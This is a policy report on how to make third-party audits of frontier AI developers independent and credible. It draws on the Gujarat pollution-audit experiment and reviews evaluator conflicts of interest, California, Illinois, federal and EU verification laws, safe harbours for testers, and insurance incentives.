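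| Particle readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished them most severely.

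Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors. It is also encouraging that better incentives changed friendly auditors' reports without anyone having to replace the auditors.

The honesty condition helps explain why the package worked. Under random assignment and central payment, an auditor lost little or no business by filing an unfavorable report, and rechecks made lies easier to discover. At a 20% recheck rate, an auditor who filed false reports on ten plants would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one rechecked.

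The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and rechecks alone leave auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. The central fund was money raised for the study, so the results do not show how to make polluters pay into one.

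An AI verifier's work would be harder to recheck than a pollution reading. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas. A second AI verifier would need the same model version, tools and confidential records. Even then, two competent teams could disagree about what the results meant. An honest AI report may also change little if nobody has the power or will to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could act on bad news, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

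### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required payment in advance. This made it harder for borrowers to withhold a fee after an unwelcome rating, but they could still hire a different agency next time.

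After Enron, the US Congress strengthened oversight of company accounts by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and restricting the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. An overseer can help, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis, when the board had already existed for several years.

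### What the remedies would cost

Pooled fees would keep a verifier's income from depending on any one developer. The money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, large customers in high-risk sectors or insurers. Brundage and colleagues list these options without choosing one, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. A fund that bought an AAL-2 audit for each of the twelve companies would need at least $12 million a year, plus the cost of running the fund and rechecking the work. An industry body in control of the fund might favour lenient verifiers, and a government in control of it could cut the budget if it disliked a finding.

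Good evidence supports random assignment as part of the Gujarat package, but the options Brundage and colleagues list concern who pays verifiers, not who chooses them. Developers would probably resist random assignment because they would have to open their most secret systems to a team they had not picked, which might also be working for a rival. The field is so small that conflicts of interest could leave only one or two verifiers to draw from. One compromise would be to draw from a list of accredited verifiers and let the developer reject one for a stated reason.

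Another way to protect verifiers from the loss of a client is to limit the share of their fees that comes from any one client. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A verifier that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within 10%, and there are only about a dozen such developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be higher for AI. A verifier could also take on business-AI clients, as long as it did not sell consulting to the developers it audits.

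Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a developer and a verifier. Brundage and colleagues support them in both directions but recognise that long ones could exclude many people who know how to test frontier models. As a compromise, a former employee could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the developer. Former employees of private AI companies may struggle to sell their shares quickly, so they would have to disclose them.

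Accreditation gives a verifier something valuable to lose. Desai, whose firm sells accredited assessments, supports it where appropriate. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification with specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. They would also increase the supply of verifiers by training academics, and would let unaccredited experts do limited technical work. Smaller verifiers would find it hardest to afford costs such as training, examinations and regular reviews. Desai also warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller developers. Gujarat's auditors already held certificates, so accreditation is unlikely to be enough without inspections.

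An "auditor of auditors" could carry out those inspections, and occasional repeat audits would increase its chance of catching a false report. Brundage and colleagues would also let it fine verifiers. Its board would include many people from outside AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove members. Such a body would need legislation to get its full powers, although state licensing of IVOs could provide some of the same oversight. It would also compete with verifiers for the same few hundred specialists.

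Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reviews of the number and quality of audits that verifiers complete. Those reviews could include rechecks, which are one of the more practical lessons from Gujarat because a frontier developer could agree to them in its contracts without waiting for a new law.

### The dispute over effective altruism

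Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its supporters consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems, and donors connected to the movement have paid for much of the field's growth. Critics see this funding as a reason to distrust the field's evaluators.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community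 has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to testing models.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a METR board member and former chief operating officer who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. The AAL proposal lists him under the AI Underwriting Company, which could use verifiers' results to sell insurance.

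These connections do not prove that anyone changed a finding. Bak-Coleman argues that public trust also depends on appearances, and points to METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. By that test, METR's refusal of company money helps, but a conflict could remain if its donors own shares in the same companies.

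The complaints about evaluators' ideology and company ties concern different mistakes. An evaluator who believes AI could end humanity may exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at Anthropic may play it down. These biases would not necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could be very strict about a distant catastrophe and still be too trusting when a friend explains why a monitoring system failed last week.

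The Forum's standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The paper also finds that AEF-1 is weak on conflicts involving family and friends, does not expressly forbid control by a competitor, and allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

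Bak-Coleman gives the invented example of a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation group. Their father, who invested in the company, also funds the group through his charity. During an evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Better disclosure rules could expose most of these conflicts, but they would not reduce an evaluator's fear that the developer will not invite it back. Only a secure right of access or a different way of choosing evaluators would do that.

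Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies or effective altruism would leave very few experienced evaluators, and the proposed replacements have interests of their own. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors would have the expertise, but they would also gain from finding fault and learning secrets. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, reasonably complains that many evaluations measure only performance and neglect problems such as how often a model writes insecure code, but his employer also sells evaluations.

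### Accounting firms' claim to the work

Accounting firms can offer large workforces and long experience of documenting evidence, managing conflicts of interest and reviewing one another's work. The Transparency Coalition, an American campaign group, predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in an accounting trade publication, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. This lesson is useful whoever does the audit, because after an accident a developer can easily rewrite its reasons for having released a model.

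The firms also want the fees. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which the accounting firm EY published in November, encourages company boards to take a more active part in overseeing AI. A partner in EY's risk-consulting business co-wrote it. A firm that advised a developer on its safety controls and later audited them would be judging its own work. Desai says that an assessor's objectivity deserves scrutiny in such a case, and the same scrutiny should apply to technical evaluators that help developers repair their safeguards.

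Neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals can do the whole job alone. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's management and evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the two could form a consortium, as an alternative to a lead auditor that hires specialists.

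The choice of lead auditor would affect independence. If an accounting firm led the audit and hired a small evaluator to test the model, the evaluator's findings would reach the public through a firm that might want other work from the same developer. The evaluator could protect itself by securing the right to publish its own findings. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their conclusions, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

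## How law can require or reward verification

Lawmakers can encourage verification in three ways. They can impose an audit duty, which requires a developer to hire a verifier. They can offer a legal benefit, such as protection in court, to a developer that chooses to hire one. They can also use licensing to control who may act as a verifier.

Each tool has a weakness on its own. With a duty but no licensing, a careless developer can satisfy the law by hiring a lenient auditor. Licensing alone may leave good verifiers with few customers. A legal benefit may attract developers that want only the protection, and a lenient verifier can provide that as easily as a strict one. By late 2026, Illinois had enacted a duty, California had dropped a legal benefit and kept a mild form of licensing, and two federal proposals combined a duty with licensing.

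### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea on which these licensing schemes draw in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the speed and expertise to write detailed technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation does not make companies accountable to the public. Under their proposal, private regulators would do the detailed work:

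1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods would achieve it.
3. Every AI company covered by the scheme must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one.
4. The government checks the results and can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

Competition for clients would give private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests. The main objection is that regulators could also compete by being lenient, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did when plants chose and paid them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes and disciplining regulators that fall short.

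A government can more easily judge regulators by their results when bad outcomes are common enough to count. Suppose the target were less than one AI catastrophe per 1,000 years of a developer's operation. By the rule of three, confirming it would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 250 years with a dozen developers. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to obtain from them.

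In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model to compare ways for a government to reward private regulators. They warn against paying only for catching unsafe behaviour, because companies will adapt to how hard regulators look, and regulators then have little reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators unless the regulators miss a danger they should have found. A government would need a way to discover such misses, such as having a second team repeat a sample of assessments.

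### California's SB 813

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but nobody has to hire one. Some descriptions of the law are wrong because legislators rewrote the bill several times. For example, *SB 813* (2026), a page by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, shows the enacted text below a summary of an earlier version that would have created a state AI commission.

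By 1 January 2028, the agency must:

- set the requirements for applications and the criteria for designation;
- develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation;
- publish the requirements and criteria, with a statement that they do not amount to state endorsement of any AI system.

The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the tests and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check this information. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

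An IVO may take payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious form of bribery, but companies can still pay their own assessors. The agency's main defence against lenient IVOs will be its power to suspend or remove them. Its procedures must take account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

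SB 813 gives IVOs no right to see a developer's models or records, so access will depend on contracts. It also does not require anyone to publish assessment findings. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation, but the report covers the IVO's own standards, methods, governance and funding.

In July 2026, legislators considered a more ambitious version of the bill. A seven-member commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced safety standard for systems that went substantially further, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). AI safety groups supported that version, and technology trade associations opposed it. Under the enacted law, the agency considers existing standards and each applicant proposes its own methods.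 This lets IVOs adopt new tests quickly, but customers may struggle to compare the conclusions of IVOs that use different tests.

From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules.

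SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Testing whether a model can hack a network might therefore fall outside the definition, even though it requires skills that few auditors have. Legislators weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

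### The liability protection California dropped

Early versions of SB 813 offered developers a strong reason to seek certification. Suppose an AI system recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and an injured patient sues the developer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the effect of certification on such a case changed from version to version, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the dates:

- In March 2025, certification was an affirmative defence. The developer could defeat the patient's claim by showing that the system held a certificate at the time of the injury.
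- In May 2025, certification instead created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The patient could still win by proving otherwise, for example with messages showing that staff knew about the error.
- In January 2026, legislators removed the presumption.

The enacted law makes the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

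Supporters of legal protection argue that voluntary verification needs a reward. A developer with a 2% chance each year of losing a $200 million lawsuit would face an expected cost of $4 million a year. If a presumption of reasonable care halved that chance, it would be worth $2 million a year, twice the estimated minimum price of an AAL-2 audit. If audit evidence reduced the chance by only a tenth, it would be worth $400,000 a year, and the developer would need some other reason to buy the audit.

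But a lenient certificate would bring the same $2 million saving as a strict one. Legal protection therefore makes certificates more valuable to careless developers, so a strict verifier stands to lose more business. It could also leave injured people to rebut a conclusion based on confidential evidence. A developer that expected the certificate to protect it in court might also do less to fix a danger outside the certificate's scope.

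A rebuttable presumption is less open to abuse than a full defence, because a court can still hold a developer responsible for dangers it knew about. But nobody has measured how reliable frontier AI audits are. California's final rule suits that uncertainty better because a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. Legislators could add a presumption later if rechecks showed that IVOs' conclusions were reliable enough to justify it.

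### Audit duties and experiments in other states

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act makes audits compulsory for frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

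Each developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. According to a summary of the Act by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

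The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and writes the framework that the auditor checks. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first penalty is about what an AAL-2 audit would cost, so fines alone are unlikely to persuade a developer to buy a thorough audit. The public report may have more effect, because it will let customers and insurers see a failure.

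Illinois SB 315 goes further than the laws it builds on. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts its audits with laws in California and New York that mostly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. New York may follow Illinois. A bill on the New York State Senate website concerns third-party verification of whether large frontier developers comply with their frameworks, and it would bar a developer's affiliates from acting as verifiers.

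Virginia decided to study licensing before creating it. Laws signed in April 2026 direct the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs. The measure passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

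Connecticut chose a pilot. A pilot can reveal practical problems that a study may miss, such as developers refusing access, but volunteers may be more careful than the companies a later law would have to cover.

### The June 2026 federal draft

Two members of the US House of Representatives released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain an IVO if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Audits would take place every six months, starting within a year of the law's enactment.

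Under the draft, an IVO would assess whether a developer followed its own rules and whether those rules and the developer's safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways.

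Two competent IVOs could give opposite answers to that question. In a simple expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster costs $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $2 billion in benefits would pass. Many people would reject that risk, especially if the benefits went mainly to the developer and its customers.

IVOs would have much stronger access rights than under SB 813. Developers would have to give them timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records that the IVOs reasonably needed. Developers could set narrow limits on this access for security reasons, but the audit report would have to describe any material limits.

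The draft also includes a legal expiry condition. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have another seven days to respond with its planned fixes and the IVO's signed opinion on whether they were adequate.

Under the draft, audit reports would go to the government and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no public version would be required. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so refusing to provide access for 30 days could cost up to $30 million.

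CAISI could also revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. This would discourage leniency, but it could also make experts reluctant to take on the most dangerous models.

The verification rules in the bipartisan AI draft would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. During that time, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulated AI development, though they could still regulate how people use AI systems. A safety group argued that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

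### The FRONTIER Act

In July, the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports. It would create different duties for companies of different sizes. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the thresholds, which count revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

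- Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks, and would publish a redacted report.
- Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to keep assessing whether their safeguards were adequate.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

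The FRONTIER Act is narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June. The California committee quotes him calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for a government to block models that fail high safety standards, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. His proposal would require the developer to show that a model was safe enough to release, whereas the Act would require the government to justify stopping it.

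The U.S. House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on the June draft's rule for revoking licences. An IVO could keep its licence after a model failed if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer had not made. This gives IVOs a reason to report bad news promptly and in detail.

The computing, revenue and spending thresholds are a weaker point because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. If better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the computing threshold, and covering them again would require a new law.

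Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it licenses expert organisations instead of fixing technical standards in law. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, and that experts agree little about the key risks. Licensing would not itself produce the missing methods, so much would depend on whether the Under Secretary was willing to reject weak plans.

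The bill would also block new state duties on transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic frontier risks. Its sponsors name Illinois's law as a target, so that law's audits might never begin. SB 813 might survive, because it imposes no duty on developers.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, with no later action recorded as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by House committees over the summer had reached the floor. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. For now, the main federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord.

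### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to show that the systems comply with the law before selling them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some biometric identification. This process is called conformity assessment. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents without an outside assessor, then declares that the system complies. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a first-party check.

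Outside assessment is more common in two areas. A provider of a biometric system must have it assessed by a notified body (a private or public assessor designated by a national authority) unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment, which often also involves a notified body.

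The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, so the EU system has some of the same incentive problems as the American ones. A notified body assessing a biometric system can examine technical documents and training data, but it can inspect the trained model only after trying other reasonable ways to verify compliance and finding them insufficient. A substantial change to the system triggers a new assessment.

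EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these rules, partly because the supporting standards were late. The duties for listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also lets them keep selling high-risk systems without these checks for longer.

### Outside evaluators in the EU's general-purpose AI code

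Frontier models fall under a different part of the AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American proposals. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

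The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with a binding law. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The code therefore rewards signing by making it clearer how to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. A developer can skip outside testing if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already been assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

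Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that a developer could plausibly rely on the second exception. The developer can show that it searched by, for example, keeping a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. Regulators will need to check whether the developer offered reasonable terms, because low pay or poor access could also explain why nobody applied.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so it does not have to rely entirely on evaluators that developers choose. It can also request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. American proposals would mostly leave the choice of verifier to developers, so this power is one of the EU system's main strengths if the Commission is willing to use it.

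### Immunity for licensed verifiers

Fear of lawsuits may keep good verifiers away from the most dangerous models. The June federal draft would give licensed IVOs broad protection. If a catastrophic risk materialised in a model an IVO had assessed, people could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

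The draft borrows this standard from an American law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person, which makes no sense for an AI audit.

Such broad protection would also cover a careless IVO, leaving the loss of its licence as the main penalty for poor work. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only verifiers that follow accepted practice. This is more balanced, but it depends on professional standards that frontier AI auditing still lacks. Until those exist, lawmakers could cap the damages an IVO owes or require it to carry insurance, so that injured people have some chance of compensation.

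### Legal protection for good-faith testers

People outside the formal system find many flaws by looking for them. An academic with no contract or permission from the developer, for example, might try to make a chatbot reveal private data. The developer's terms of use may forbid such tests, and the academic could lose access to the model or face a claim under computer-misuse law, even after reporting the flaw privately.

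*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from account suspensions. It argues that without these protections, researchers avoid some tests or work only with the developer's approval, which lets the developer influence who examines its products.

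Developers have reasonable concerns about blanket protection for testers. A criminal looking for weapons advice could claim to be a researcher, and an automated system that bans suspicious accounts cannot easily tell the two apart. Even an honest tester can cause harm by publishing a working attack too early. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing showed that a test can affect outsiders who never agreed to take part. Any safe harbour should therefore leave testers responsible for harm to outsiders.

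Signatories to the EU code must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. A developer generally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days after learning of it.

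This protects evaluators whom a developer has accepted, but those who test without an invitation may still be at risk. The June federal draft would protect employees and contractors from retaliation, but probably not a researcher whose only connection to a company was a customer account.

In a few cases, a developer's permission does not make a test legal. Testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material may be a crime, so the British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised testers do it. A general law could protect testers through broad permission for low-risk tests and advance approval for work that involves illegal material or dangerous weapons.

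### The main laws and proposals compared

The table is current as of early December 2026, except for the federal bill, whose status was last recorded in September. It leaves out Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot.

| Law or proposal | Legal force | Trigger | Who chooses the verifier | Access | Publication | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; using an IVO is voluntary | A developer decides to hire an IVO | The developer | Set by contract | No duty to publish findings | The IVO can lose its designation; no penalty for a developer that does not hire one |
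| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue the year before | The developer; the auditor can have no financial interest in it | The Act sets requirements | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue the year before | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Reports go to the government | Up to $1 million per violation per day; the IVO can lose its licence |
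| FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committees | Over 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending thresholds for each duty | The developer; IVOs need a licence | Unredacted materials for IVOs | Redacted version of the yearly audit | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | A listed use or regulated product | Often nobody, because the provider checks itself; otherwise usually the provider | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Public register for most listed uses | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; removal from the market |
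| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Model with systemic risk | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | Suitable access for evaluators, including to versions with fewer safeguards | Summaries where needed to manage risk | For breaching the underlying duties, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

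## How insurers can use verification

Insurers pay for the harms they cover, so they have a direct interest in whether a safety claim is true, whereas a verifier that misses a danger seldom pays for the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers would therefore be demanding customers for verification. Three of its authors, including the lead author, work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells both certification and insurance. Most of the policies the paper discusses are for businesses that build or use AI agents on top of someone else's model, not for frontier developers.

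### Underwriting and what can go wrong with it

Underwriting means deciding whom to insure, for which losses and at what price (the premium). An exclusion is a kind of loss the insurer will not pay for, and the policy limit is the most it will pay in total.

An applicant usually knows more about its own carelessness than the insurer does. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, careful companies may decide it is too expensive and leave. The careless ones stay, claims rise and the insurer has to charge more, which drives out more careful companies. This is adverse selection again, with the insurer in the position of the hospital that could not tell two developers apart.

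Moral hazard begins after the sale, when a company takes less care because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Insurers usually make the company pay the first part of each loss, called the deductible, so that it still has a reason to be careful.

### Four uses for a verifier's findings

An insurer can make an outside check a condition of cover. Cyber insurers already expect basic controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They used to rely mostly on questionnaires, which applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. An outside check is less likely to be wrong. After a loss, an insurer may refuse to pay a company that let a required safeguard lapse. This encourages companies to maintain their safeguards, but it could also leave a company without cover because of a technical breach of the policy that had little to do with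 the accident.

Insurers can also use the findings to set premiums. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

Insurers could also use verification to restore cover that an exclusion has removed. A bank whose general policy excludes AI might buy the cover back after an outside tester has examined its AI customer-service agent. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the new exclusions to create this kind of "repurchase demand".

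Finally, an insurer can monitor a customer during the policy, as some car insurers do with devices that record how people drive. A model provider could tell the insurer which model version a customer uses, whether its filters are on and how often its agent moves money. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring may also change how customers behave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an American study in which drivers who chose to be monitored became 30% safer. Those drivers were already safer than average, so a reckless company might improve less.

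### What a check is worth to a careful company

In a hypothetical market of 100 companies, half are safe, with an expected loss of $1 million a year each, and half are unsafe, with an expected loss of $5 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each company the average, $3 million a year. This price excludes the insurer's costs and profit.

The insurer then finds a check that passes 90% of safe companies and 20% of unsafe ones. If all 100 take it, 45 safe and 10 unsafe companies pass, while 5 safe and 40 unsafe companies fail. The fair prices become:

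after a pass: (45 × $1 million + 10 × $5 million) ÷ 55 ≈ $1.73 million

after a fail: (5 × $1 million + 40 × $5 million) ÷ 45 ≈ $4.56 million

A safe company has a 90% chance of the lower price and a 10% chance of the higher one, so it expects to pay $2.01 million, which is $0.99 million less than the pooled price. If the check is an audit costing $1 million, roughly the estimated minimum for AAL-2, the audit costs slightly more than it saves.

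The answer changes if the insurer stops offering untested companies the pooled price. Suppose it assumes that any company refusing the check is unsafe and charges that company $5 million.

| Yearly cost | Safe company | Unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled price, no check | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected price with the check | $2.01 million | $3.99 million |
| Expected price plus the audit | $3.01 million | $4.99 million |
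| Price for refusing the check | $5 million | $5 million |

The safe company now gains $1.99 million by taking the audit. Even the unsafe company gains about $10,000, because it has a one-in-five chance of passing. Safe companies gain whenever the untested price exceeds about $3.01 million, so the insurer can persuade them with an untested price below $5 million.

However, the average company now pays $4 million instead of $3 million, and the extra $1 million goes to the auditor. So far the audit has only moved costs from safe companies to unsafe ones, so to be worth its price overall, it has to reduce losses.

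These prices might lead some companies to become safer, because a company that does so cuts its expected premium by $1.98 million. Under the pooled price it would have saved nothing. An unsafe company that could fix its problems for $1.5 million a year would now do so, and its expected loss would fall by $4 million. A company that had to spend $3 million on the same improvement would not make it, even though the improvement would be worth more than it cost. A more accurate check would bring the premium saving closer to the full $4 million.

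A safe company may also decide not to buy insurance. Its expected loss is $1 million, well below the premium even if it passes verification. It would buy cover mainly if a single large loss could ruin it, or if a customer or lender required it.

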